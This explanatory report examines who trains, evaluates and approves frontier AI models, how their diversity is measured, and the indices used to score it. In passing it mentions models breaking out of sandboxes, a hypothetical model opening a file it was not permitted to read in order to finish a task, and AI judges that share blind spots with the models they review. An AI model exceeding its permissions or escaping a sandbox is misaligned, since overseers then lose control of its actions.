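# Diversity of the teams that train, evaluate and approve frontier AI systems, and how it is measured

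## Who trains, tests and approves a frontier model, and what counts as diversity

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers, engineers and paid raters train it. Evaluators test what it can do and how it behaves. A few executives, working with advisers and a board, approve it by deciding that its risks are acceptable and that people may use it. This approval is called sign-off. The diversity of these groups is the extent to which their members differ in sex, nationality, professional training, skills and beliefs.

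People who want such groups to be diverse give two reasons. The first is that the work gives people influence over a technology that many others have to live with, so in fairness candidates of every background should have a fair chance at it. The second is that mixed groups decide better, because one member notices what another overlooks. Experiments on group judgement can test only the second reason, because the fairness argument would hold even if mixed groups judged no better than uniform ones. The record of how laboratories test and approve their models is also relevant to the second.

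Many practitioners already believe the second reason. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 professionals at a software company that operates in Brazil and Portugal. They worked on four AI projects, ranging from education to facial recognition. The interviewees credited diversity with six benefits, including spotting bias, bringing empathy to the work and broadening how a team approaches problems. But the researchers chose the projects by convenience, had no homogeneous team for comparison and relied on the participants' own accounts. The interviews help explain how diversity might benefit a team, but they can't establish that it does or by how much.

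### One model, from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient example. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its system card, a long document in which a developer reports how it trained and tested a model.

The training data came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. Anthropic filtered this material, trained the model on it, and then trained the model further to behave in line with a "constitution", the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Crowd workers hired through outside platforms helped the company's own researchers and engineers. Some of their work feeds training, such as picking the better of two answers (preference selection), while other tasks, such as trying to provoke bad behaviour (adversarial testing), are closer to evaluation. The same worker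 can therefore contribute to both training and evaluation. The card's paragraph on these workers covers their tasks and the company's standards for pay and safe working conditions, but doesn't give their number, countries or languages.

The first approval came well before any customer saw the model. Early signs of the model's ability worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review of alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February and became testers too, as their reports on its strengths and weaknesses went into the assessment.

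Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model, looking at cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also brought in an outside research organisation and a clinical psychiatrist for a separate study of the model's welfare. That is an unusual range of professions, although the company still does most of the testing itself. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most evaluations in-house, and input from outsiders contributed to the decision to launch.

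Published accounts name only a few outside testers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists three for the next version: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own; and Frontier Design. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the testers of its Gemini 3 model. It also made the better-decisions argument for diversity, crediting outside experts with "fresh perspectives and diverse expertise".

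Very few people take part in the final stage. For Mythos Preview, subject-matter experts wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the "ultimate determination" of how the model changed Anthropic's published risk assessment. Other companies involve more groups in the decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the executives and may consult outside experts. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee the most severe risks for the purposes of EU law, and a committee of the parent foundation's board oversees material changes to the framework. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews ethics and safety assessments.

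These few people now have more room for judgement. Mythos Preview scored so close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests that the scores stopped being informative. That left noisy trend lines and the impressions of employees, which the company calls subjective and not necessarily reliable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, sees the same shift at all the major laboratories, where staff run a variety of tests and then judge the overall picture. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one whose leaders only want to appear safe. The make-up of the group matters most when decisions rest on overall impressions because, unlike a score of 62 against a limit of 60, an impression depends on who forms it.

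### AI systems in the team

AI systems now do some of the work, so a list of the people involved is no longer complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Across Google as a whole, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 working days of effort by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) for every working day of human labour.

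These numbers do not measure how the thinking was divided between people and AI. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that humans remain involved even in the parts that AI is automating. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. The share of changes that staff handed over completely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. A human checked every change before release, and people kept the main role in choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

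According to iXBT, the finding of no acceleration draws on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists and an internal index of 92 tests. The index rose about 30% faster after 1 April than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that about six weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both claims could be true if AI's help is real but still too small to stand out in the index. Still, twelve insiders are a small sample for this question, and a reader would want to know how they differed from one another.

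AI systems also do part of the evaluation. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. The company calculates that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Another Claude model judges whether coding sessions succeeded. The tests of Mythos 5.1 included an automated audit of its behaviour, and Claude reviewed the company's written assessment of the model's alignment.

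Companies say that people still approve their models. OpenAI states that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and that high-level planning is only a minimal fraction of what its agents write. AI's share of the work is therefore largest in training, smaller in evaluation and, officially, zero in approval. A count of staff by sex or nationality covers everyone who approves a model but only a shrinking part of the work of building one, even as each remaining engineer directs more of that work.

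### Four kinds of difference

Researchers who study software teams commonly sort differences between people into social, informational and value diversity. De Souza Santos and colleagues add cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people process information and solve problems. A slightly different division suits frontier AI, because much depends on whether a person can carry out a particular test.

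*Demographic* attributes are the ones most personnel files record: sex, ethnicity, age and nationality. A pool of raters who are nearly all under 35 has little age diversity, even if its members differ in other ways.

*Professional* attributes are a person's discipline and career history, including former employers. Suppose a company hires eight safety researchers from five countries whose previous jobs were all at the same rival laboratory. The team is diverse in nationality, but its members have similar career histories and may well have learned the same habits about what to test.

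*Expertise* is what a person can competently test, and a job title is a poor guide to it. Two biologists may have the same degree from the same university, but only one may have grown viruses and be able to tell whether a model's laboratory instructions would work. Staff figures would count both as biologists, although the other would contribute very little to that evaluation.

*Viewpoint* covers beliefs about risk, politics and moral outlook. It can affect how evaluators interpret the same ambiguous result, such as a model reading a file it had no permission to open, apparently to finish a task. An evaluator who expects advanced AI to escape human control may see this as an early warning, while a colleague who thinks that fear is overblown may record it as a software fault.

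Cognitive diversity cuts across all four. Personnel records don't capture it, so researchers have to test people individually to measure it.

The four kinds overlap, since nationality may go along with political outlook and discipline usually goes along with expertise. But the overlap is loose, which makes it hard to check the better-decisions argument against published figures. That argument depends on team members noticing different faults. Differences in expertise and viewpoint help with this fairly directly. Differences in sex or age help only as far as they bring different experience or knowledge, and how much they bring depends on the task. It is perhaps a great deal when raters judge whether a joke is demeaning, and probably much less when engineers look for a memory leak. Difference also has drawbacks. De Souza Santos and colleagues cite earlier research in which communication barriers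 and personal conflict slowed decisions in mixed teams.

Heterogeneity, which is how much the members of a group differ from one another, is also distinct from representativeness, which is how closely the group matches a reference population. A panel of Kenyan nurses might closely match Kenya's nurses in age and sex, yet include only one profession and one nationality.

### Two meanings of "independent"

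When a company announces that independent experts have reviewed its model, "independent" can mean either of two things. The reviewers may have nothing to gain or lose from the verdict, or their errors may have a low correlation, so that when one reviewer misses a fault, the others are not much more likely than usual to miss it too. Reviewers with no stake in the verdict can still miss the same faults, though people tend to assume that the first kind of independence brings the second.

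Three academics who review a model without pay and own no shares in any AI company have no financial interest in the result, but they can still make the same errors. Suppose they studied under the same professor and use the same set of test questions. If that set contains nothing on, say, deception in Portuguese, all three will miss the model's tendency to deceive in Portuguese. Their errors are almost perfectly correlated, so a company that consults all three learns little more than it would from one.

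The three academics could be replaced by a security engineer who holds shares in the developer, a biologist who consults for its main competitor, and a linguist whom the developer pays by the hour. The engineer gains from a quick release, the biologist from a delay, and the linguist from a long list of things still to test. None of them is disinterested, but their skills and interests differ, so a mistake by one doesn't make the others much more likely to make the same mistake. If each misses a given fault one time in five and the misses are unrelated, all three will miss it less than one time in a hundred, compared with one time in five for the academics, who miss it together.

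In this example, the biologist's opposite interest helps keep the reviewers' errors from becoming correlated. If all three held shares in the developer, each would have a reason to lean towards "safe", and their errors would start to correlate even though their skills still differed. Shared training and shared tools also cause correlated errors, and a rule against conflicts of interest removes only the shared interest.

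AI reviewers show the problem clearly because they own no shares and draw no salary, yet can still share blind spots with the model they review. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had led a session off course, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, acting as judge, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time. As Anthropic points out, this isn't a fair comparison, because it chose moments at which the human's choice left room for improvement. The judge could also see how the session turned out, which should have corrected some errors. But where hindsight doesn't help and both models have the same blind spot, the judge will rate a mistake as a good idea, and adding more copies of the judge won't correct it.

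## Where figures on team composition come from and what they show

Outsiders can't see a laboratory's personnel files, so they estimate its make-up from voluntary company reports, government filings, staff members' online profiles and the names on research papers. Most of these figures concern sex. Women take roughly a fifth of new jobs with the title that AI laboratories commonly give their technical staff. They hold between a quarter and a third of AI jobs more broadly, and about half of the much lower-paid jobs in data annotation. Figures on ethnicity, education and nationality are scarcer and rarely cover a particular laboratory.

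### What companies publish

Employers are best placed to collect these figures because they know who works for them and can ask staff how they describe themselves. Google was the first major technology company to publish such figures, in 2014. According to HR Brew (2025), Google's 2024 report showed that women made up 33.8% of US employees, compared with 29.0% ten years earlier, and Black workers made up 5.7%. Fortune (2025) reports that 32.8% of Google's leaders were women, 5.1% were Black and 4.3% were Hispanic.

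Google's workforce totals combine people who sell advertising or run data centres with those who train Gemini. Google DeepMind has only a few thousand employees and is based in London, so figures for Google's US staff exclude many of them and count the rest within a much larger workforce. Google's average would barely change even if DeepMind employed hardly any women.

Google, Microsoft and Meta published no diversity report in 2025, amid political pressure against diversity programmes. Microsoft confirmed its decision to Game File, ending a run of reports that went back to at least 2015. A company spokesperson quoted by The Mainstream said Microsoft had moved to formats that are "more dynamic and accessible". Meta's last report, published in 2024, described its 2023 workforce, according to Gazetteer SF. Amazon, Apple and Nvidia did publish reports in 2025. According to the summary of those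 reports in Allwork.Space (2025), technology workforces were still about 70% male worldwide at the end of 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic appear never to have published a workforce diversity report. Fortune (2026) noted in August that neither had published a sustainability report, which is where many companies put their staff figures. Isolated figures may exist in interviews or blog posts, but they wouldn't show how either company's workforce changed from year to year.

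### What governments and investors receive

The US government gets a better count than the public does. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to file a yearly form, the EEO-1, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work. Employers use the form to report how many men and women, and how many people of each race and ethnicity, work in each of 10 job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The data typically cover more than 50 million employees, according to the news agency AP.

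A laboratory's form would still show little about its teams, because the job categories are broad. The engineer who trains a model, the virologist who tests it and the lawyer who reads its contracts all count as "Professionals". The form covers only staff in the United States. Raters who work through outside platforms belong on another company's form, or on none if they are self-employed or live abroad. The EEOC publishes totals by industry and job category, not each company's form, although a court case led to the release of many federal contractors' forms.

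Even the totals may soon stop being published. The EEOC's latest public data are for 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic were much smaller than they are now. It collected data for 2024 but hasn't released them. In July 2026 its commissioners voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the EEO-1 form. According to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026), the agency sent a final rule to the White House for review on 9 November and had never opened a filing window for 2025 data. The reporting requirement technically stands until that rule takes effect. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is one of several states with their own reporting rules, but data filed with a state agency aren't necessarily made public.

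A company that sells shares to the American public must name its directors and senior executives in securities filings and give their ages and recent careers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares in August 2026. The people who train and test models usually rank too low to be named in these filings.

### LinkedIn's study of August 2026

The fullest recent figures come from a study of women in AI that LinkedIn's research institute published in August 2026. The researchers took data on hires from members' profiles and data on pay from job advertisements. According to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom*, women made up 26% of US hires into AI roles in 2025 and half of hires into other roles.

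The share was only 18% for "member of technical staff", a title common at AI laboratories for people who do both research and engineering. Of these figures, this one comes closest to covering the people who build frontier models, but the match is imperfect because chip and software companies have used the same title for decades. WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026), a compilation of published figures, reports that women's share of these roles fell from 23% in 2021 to 19% in May 2026.

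Men and women were about equally common among data annotators, who label and judge the examples that models learn from. The median advertised salary was $51,000 for annotators and $223,000 for members of technical staff, so the two groups differed sharply in pay as well as sex ratio. The annotator figure is probably a weaker guide to frontier models than the technical staff figure, because many annotators live outside the United States and people who do this work for a few hours a week may never mention it on LinkedIn.

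LinkedIn studied leadership in a sample of about 15,000 companies in 27 countries. Carrier Management (2026) reports that women held 13% of C-suite AI positions at AI companies, against about 19% in other sectors. Across all ranks, women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% elsewhere. Cox, a journalist writing in The Persistent, adds that women held 29% of entry-level AI jobs at AI companies, so their share falls by more than half between entry level and the C-suite.

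Cox also reports that LinkedIn defines an AI company as one in which at least a tenth of jobs are explicitly AI-related. A start-up of 40 people with four machine-learning engineers would qualify, while a large company with thousands of such engineers might not, if AI-related jobs made up less than a tenth of its total. The 13% therefore covers many firms, most of which have never trained a frontier model, and the figure for the leading laboratories could be much higher or lower.

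LinkedIn also estimated that, after adjusting for factors such as country and type of role, women's share was 15.3 percentage points lower in the C-suite than below it, 9.7 points lower in AI roles than in other roles, and 5.2 points lower at AI companies than at other companies. WomenTech Network warns against adding the three together. The estimates are associations and don't show what causes each gap. The 5.2-point gap at AI companies, for example, could come from how they recruit, which jobs women apply for, or how many women leave.

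Some press coverage has misreported the results. Burleigh (2026), in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*, presents the 18% as women's share of everyone in the job, when it is their share of new hires. The article also reports percentage points as per cent. This second error matters because ten percentage points below 40% is 30%, while ten per cent below 40% is 36%.

### Why the estimates disagree

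Other estimates are much higher. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, puts women at 34.3% of US "AI talent" in 2025, also based on LinkedIn data. The same report includes a dataset from the company Zeki that covers people who have produced visible AI work such as papers, data or models. Women were about 28% of the US total in that dataset. The World Economic Forum (2025) found that women were 29.4% of the LinkedIn members who listed AI engineering skills, up from 23.5% in 2018.

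| Women's share | Group | Place and year | Hires or existing workforce | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | C-suite AI leaders at AI companies | 27 countries, 2026 | Existing | Carrier Management |
| 18% | Members of technical staff | US, 2025 | Hires | Axios |
| 26% | All AI roles | US, 2025 | Hires | Axios |
| 27% | AI roles at AI companies | 27 countries, 2026 | Existing | Carrier Management |
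| 28% | AI authors and inventors | US, 2025 | Existing | Stanford HAI |
| 29% | Members listing AI engineering skills | LinkedIn, 2025 | Existing | World Economic Forum |
| 34% | AI talent at any employer | US, 2025 | Existing | Stanford HAI |

The 26% and 34% figures differ partly because the lower one counts people who started a job in 2025 and the higher one counts everybody already in the workforce. New hires change the makeup of a workforce slowly. If a group of 100 people, 34 of them women, adds 30 recruits of whom 26% are women, the share of women drops to about 32%. A second year of hiring at the same growth rate brings it to just under 31%, if men and women leave at the same rate.

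But that can't be the whole explanation. If women had made up only about a quarter of hires for many years, their share of the workforce should have fallen by now, but Stanford HAI found that the gender balance had stayed mostly flat since 2016. Either the low share of hires is recent or the two figures cover different jobs. Some people also move into AI work without changing employer. *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI website, defines a hire as a member adding a new employer, so a statistician who became a machine-learning engineer at the same bank would join the AI workforce without counting as a hire.

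The figures also depend on what counts as an AI job. According to the same note, LinkedIn sorts members' job titles into about 3,600 types of job and treats a type as an AI job if the work requires AI skills. Machine-learning engineers qualify, and so do data scientists, many of whom work for banks, hospitals and shops. LinkedIn's count of skills depends on what members write about themselves, such as knowing TensorFlow, a programming toolkit for machine learning. The World Economic Forum cautions that under-reporting may hide some women with AI skills. If women are less likely than men to list a skill they have, the 29.4% figure is too low.

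Women's share of AI talent also varies by country. It is 34% in the United States, 30% in Britain and 25% in Germany, so an average over 27 countries will probably be lower than an American figure even if both use the same definitions.

The best available guess for women's share of technical staff at a frontier laboratory is probably 18% or 19%, while the 34% figure covers AI work across the whole American economy. An older UNESCO estimate in WomenTech Network's compilation puts women's share of technical jobs at major machine-learning companies at 20%. Women earned 51 of the 295 American doctorates in AI in 2024, or 17%. A laboratory that recruited only from those graduates, without regard to sex, would have about the same proportion of women. This bears on the fairness argument because it suggests some of the imbalance arises before anyone applies to a laboratory. The share of doctorates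 can't explain the further drop in women's share between entry-level jobs and the C-suite.

### Guessing sex and ethnicity from names

Few large datasets record everyone's sex. In its earlier research on gender, LinkedIn used members' own statements where available and otherwise inferred their sex from pronouns or first names. Researchers who work from author lists usually have only the names.

Inferring gender from names produces predictable errors. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. Many Chinese given names, when written in Latin letters, lose the characters and tones that would help a reader guess. The software has only two categories, so its figures don't show people who are neither men nor women.

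Even a small error rate biases the result. If women's true share is *p* and the software misreads a fraction *e* of each sex, the measured share is

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

If a method misclassifies 5% of men as women and 5% of women as men, a group that is 18% women will appear to be 21.2% women, because there are more men to misclassify. A group that is 50% women will still appear to be 50% women. Errors of this kind would therefore make the gender balance of technical staff and annotators look more similar than it is.

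Researchers can drop the names that the software marks as ambiguous, but this helps only if the people they drop resemble the people they keep. In AI, which has many Chinese researchers, it would remove those researchers disproportionately.

Ethnicity is even harder to infer from names. Someone named Lee may be Korean, Chinese or English, and Black and white Americans share surnames such as Williams and Johnson. The surname Chen also doesn't show whether a person grew up in Shanghai or San Francisco, which might affect how they judge a model's answers.

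### Counting safety staff from the web

The number of people who work on safety is also uncertain. In early 2026 the leading laboratories declined to give staff figures to a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, who then turned to Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London. Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. According to the column, which Mint republished, it found 373 such people among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or at most about 3.4%. Anthropic had 119 of them, nearly a third.

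The count could be too high or too low. The columnist describes the 373 as working full time on safety, but Glass.ai deliberately included fellows on temporary contracts and bug bounty participants, who are outsiders rewarded for finding flaws, and this raises the count. A crawler also can't find people who have no public profile, and it will miss some whose title is just "member of technical staff", although Glass.ai tried to include them.

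OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, and xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said that safety work was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks. This is partly a dispute about definitions. An engineer who spends half the week filtering weapons research out of the training data is doing safety work by any ordinary standard, but may not mention it on LinkedIn. Still, the three companies could have corrected the estimates from their payroll records, and none of them offered another number.

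The figure is useful as an order of magnitude, because even if the true number were three times as high, about nine in ten employees would still be working on something else. But the column doesn't break down the 373 by sex, nationality or discipline. They might include five biologists or fifty, and that difference would matter more than the total to a company that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

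### Education, nationality and former employers

AI workers are highly educated. In another part of the LinkedIn study, which CIO Dive reports, people with at least a bachelor's degree filled 91% of AI jobs and more than 95% of the best-paid ones. Among the 220,520 American authors and inventors in Zeki's data, 42% had a PhD and another 34% had a master's degree. The share with a PhD was 51% in Britain and 19% in India. These groups are far larger than the staff of the leading laboratories, so the percentages are only a rough guide to who works there. They also don't show what people studied, and a team with doctorates in both machine learning and medicine is more varied than one with the same number of doctorates in machine learning alone.

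Counts like Zeki's include only people who leave a public trace, and company researchers may be leaving fewer. Stanford HAI found that industry contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, even as companies' share of notable new models kept growing. The 100 most-cited publications are a narrow sample, and recent papers are still gathering citations. But if a laboratory publishes less, author lists cover less of its staff. These lists may also mix outside collaborators with full-time employees, and people who spent a week on the project with people who spent a year, and they often omit raters. A system card may give only the company's name.

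Figures that seem to show nationality often measure where people work or live. Stanford HAI assigns a paper to countries according to its authors' institutions, so the work of a French citizen at a Californian laboratory counts as American. It had no country for 39% of AI publications in 2024. It also reports that the United States gained a net 1.2 AI workers for every 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025. LinkedIn measures this from changes in members' stated location, so a Brazilian who moves from Paris to San Francisco counts as an arrival from France. Neither measure records citizenship or where a person grew up.

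Former employers should be easier to trace, since most people list them on their profiles. A crawl like Glass.ai's could in principle show how many of one laboratory's evaluators had come from another. Some people have moved between laboratories, such as Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. It is harder to say how common such moves are among the people who test models, and the LinkedIn and Stanford figures don't cover this.

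### Inside the teams

All these figures are averages over companies, industries or countries, but small groups make the decisions about a model. According to the Bloomberg column, about twelve of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of its Nobel-winning work on protein folding, and one person was the main author of Claude's constitution. A reader would learn almost nothing about the people who did that work from an accurate count of the staff at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

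The makeup of small groups varies widely by chance. If a laboratory's technical staff were 18% women and it formed teams of twelve at random, the average team would have about two women, but about 9% of teams would have none (0.82 to the power of 12). With teams of four, about 45% would have none. Real teams are less mixed than random ones if people with similar skills or friends in common end up working together. So an outsider can't work out the makeup of a company's biology evaluation team from the company's average, or infer how the company chose the four people who approved a model from the fact alone that they are all men.

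None of the sources here gives separate figures, even by sex, for the staff at a frontier laboratory who train models, those who evaluate them and those who approve them. Privacy is a fair reason not to publish figures for a team of five, because percentages would identify individuals, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold totals for the hundreds of people who evaluate models or the thousands who build them.

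## Indices of team heterogeneity: formulas, a worked example and limits

Heterogeneity can mean at least three things, and a formula that suits one can give nonsense for another. The management scholars Harrison and Klein (2007) separated them in *What's the Difference?*. Variety is difference in kind, such as profession. Separation is difference in position along a scale, such as how dangerous people think a model is. Disparity is inequality in something people want, such as pay or authority. Harrison and Klein were trying to explain why a fast-growing body of research on mixed teams had produced such weak and inconsistent results. They argued that this was partly because researchers often had one kind of difference in mind and used the formula for another.

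A team whose members are all alike scores zero on any of these measures. Variety is greatest when every member is of a different kind, separation when half the team is at each end of the scale, and disparity when one member has all of the resource being measured and the rest have none.

### A committee of eight

Suppose a laboratory asks a committee of eight whether a model is safe to release. Five members are machine-learning researchers, and the others are a security specialist, a biologist and a lawyer. Asked to rate their worry from 1 to 7, the five researchers all answer 2 and the other three all answer 6. One of the researchers owns $9 million of the company's shares, and the other seven members own $1 million each. Real answers would be less tidy.

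In the table, *p* is the share of members in a category, *K* the number of categories and *n* the number of members. A member's score or holding is *x*, the group's mean is *m*, and the scale runs from *l* to *u*.

| Type | Index | Formula | Range | Committee's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety (profession) | Blau | 1 − Σ*p*² | 0 to (*K* − 1)/*K* | 0.5625 out of 0.75 |
| Variety (profession) | Shannon entropy | −Σ*p* ln *p* | 0 to ln *K* | 1.07 out of 1.39 |
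| Separation (worry) | Standard deviation | √(Σ(*x* − *m*)²/*n*) | 0 to (*u* − *l*)/2 | 1.94 out of 3 |
| Disparity (shares) | Coefficient of variation | standard deviation/*m* | 0 to √(*n* − 1) | 1.32 out of 2.65 |
| Disparity (shares) | Gini | Σ∣*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*∣/(2*n*²*m*) | 0 to 1 − 1/*n* | 0.44 out of 0.875 |

### Variety

The Blau index is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each profession. The researchers contribute 0.625² and the other three professions 0.125² each, so the sum is 0.4375 and the index is 0.5625. This is the chance that two people drawn at random from the committee have different professions, if the same person can be drawn twice. The statistician Edward Simpson proposed the underlying measure in 1949 for counting species.

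The maximum score depends on the number of categories, so raw scores for different attributes aren't comparable. With four professions the maximum is 0.75, and the committee scores 75% of that. With two sexes the maximum is 0.5, so a committee of four men and four women would score lower on sex than this committee does on profession, even though its professions are unevenly represented. Dividing each score by the maximum for that attribute corrects for this.

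Shannon entropy comes from the theory of communication, and management researchers often call it Teachman's index. It also rises with the number of categories and with how evenly people are spread across them. The committee's 1.07 is 77% of the maximum, a ratio that ecologists call Pielou's evenness.

Neither 0.5625 nor 1.07 means much to someone who hasn't worked with these indices. A more intuitive figure is the effective number of categories, meaning how many equally common professions would produce the same score. For Blau it is 1/Σ*p*², or 2.3. For entropy it is *e* raised to the power of the entropy, or 2.9. Both belong to a family that the ecologist Mark Hill described in 1973:

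(Σ*p^q*)^(1/(1 − *q*)).

Setting *q* to 0 counts the professions and gives 4. Letting *q* approach 1 gives the entropy figure of 2.9, and setting it to 2 gives 2.3. As *q* rises, rare professions get less weight.

The right choice depends on how the committee reaches decisions. If a lone biologist can spot a flaw in a test of pathogen knowledge and the others will believe her, her profession should get nearly full weight, and 4 or 2.9 is the more useful number. If the committee decides by majority vote, the five researchers can outvote everyone else, and even 2.3 seems too high. The effective number does not count independent opinions in either case.

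### Separation and disparity

The standard deviation of the committee's worry scores is 1.94. It would reach its maximum of 3 if four members answered 1 and four answered 7. The formula doesn't include profession, so eight machine-learning researchers could have maximum separation in their views and no professional variety. Harrison and Klein also give an index based on the average distance between members, but see no particular advantage in it over the standard deviation.

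Shareholdings need a different formula because the direction of the inequality matters. Suppose seven members owned $9 million each and one owned $1 million. The standard deviation would be the same as before, but most people would say wealth was less concentrated. The coefficient of variation would fall from 1.32 to 0.33 and the Gini coefficient from 0.44 to 0.11.

Authority can be far more unequal than shares. If seven members advise and one decides, disparity in decision-making power is at its maximum for a group of eight, a Gini coefficient of 0.875. Anthropic's procedure for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a single officer decides, comes close to this. A company with this kind of procedure could double the number of professions among its advisers without changing who decides.

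Using the wrong index can reverse a finding. According to a review that Harrison and Klein cite, the coefficient of variation was the most widely used diversity index in management research, even though many of the studies concerned opinions or knowledge. Suppose age stands for different kinds of experience in a team of eight. The coefficient is high for a team with one old member and seven young ones, and low for a team with one young member and seven old ones, although both teams contain two generations. If the laboratory relabelled the worry scale to run from −3 to +3, the coefficient would go from 0.55 to −3.9 without any change in opinion.

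The same attribute can represent different types of diversity, so the same data can need different formulas. Harrison and Klein's example is age. On a committee about retirement benefits, old and young members may want opposite things, which is separation. Among engineers repairing an ageing computer system, old and young members may know different programming methods, which is variety. In an orchestra or a police squad, older members may have more standing, which is disparity.

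### Small groups

One appointment can change a small committee's score sharply. If another machine-learning researcher replaces the biologist, the Blau index falls from 0.56 to 0.41 and the effective number of professions from 2.3 to 1.7. If an economist replaces one of the researchers instead, the index rises to 0.69 and the effective number to 3.2. In a department of 80 with the same mix as the original committee, replacing one biologist with a researcher would lower the index only from 0.56 to 0.55. A large year-to-year change in a committee's score may therefore result from a single resignation rather than a new policy.

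Differences in group size also bias comparisons between groups. *Size does matter* (Biemann and Kearney, 2010) examined how the common diversity measures behave when the groups in a sample differ in size. If a company draws its teams at random from a large pool whose Blau index is *B*, teams of *n* people will score *B*(*n* − 1)/*n* on average. For a pool with an index of 0.5625, teams of four average 0.42, teams of eight 0.49 and teams of twenty 0.53, so the small teams look more uniform even though the company picked everyone in the same way.

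Multiplying by *n*/(*n* − 1) removes this bias. For the committee, 0.5625 × 8/7 is about 0.64, which is the chance that two different members picked at random have different professions. The equivalent correction for the standard deviation is dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*.

This correction is right for comparing how teams of different sizes were put together, or for estimating the make-up of the pool from a few teams. It isn't needed to describe a single committee, so Harrison and Klein divide by *n*. It can also mislead, because a lawyer and a biologist working as a pair get a corrected score of 1, and so do eight people from eight professions. That may suit someone who wants to know whether a company selects evenly across professions, but not someone who wants to know how many kinds of knowledge a team has, since the larger group has more.

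### Same score, different group

A committee of six men and two women has a Blau index of 0.375, and so does a committee of two men and six women, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups. That is reasonable for a measure of heterogeneity, but the index does not show whether women are under-represented.

A simple measure of representativeness is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's share of the committee and its share of the reference population. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 when the two have no categories in common. Compared with a population that is half women, both committees score 0.25. Compared with technical staff who are 18% women, the committee with two women scores 0.07 and the one with six women scores 0.57.

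The choice of population can therefore matter more than the choice of formula. An eight-person committee matches those technical staff most closely when it has one woman, but its Blau index is then only 0.22. A laboratory that calls this committee representative and a critic who disagrees could both be right, if the laboratory compares it with its engineers and the critic compares it with the people who use the model.

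### When categories are near or far apart

The Blau index treats any two professions as equally different. But a security specialist and a machine-learning researcher probably share much of their training, while a lawyer shares very little with either. The statistician C. R. Rao's quadratic entropy allows for this by giving each pair of categories a distance, *d*:

Σ*dᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ*, added up over all pairs of different categories, with each pair counted in both directions.

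The result is the average distance between two randomly drawn members. If every distance is 1, it equals the Blau index of 0.5625. If the distance between machine learning and security is 0.2 and all the others remain at 1, the committee's score drops to 0.44. Replacing the security specialist with an economist, at a distance of 1 from everyone, would bring the score back to 0.56. The Blau index would be 0.5625 in all three cases.

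Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, later generalised Rao's formula. *Measuring Diversity of Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Freire, Porcaro and Gómez, 2020) gives his version as Σ(*dᵢⱼ*)^α(*pᵢpⱼ*)^β, where the exponents set how strongly the distances and the shares affect the result. With α at 0 and β at 1, the distances drop out and the formula becomes the Blau index. With both at 1, it is Rao's. Stirling's framework has three components: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly people fill them) and disparity (how unlike the categories are). Harrison and Klein use "disparity" differently, to mean inequality between people.

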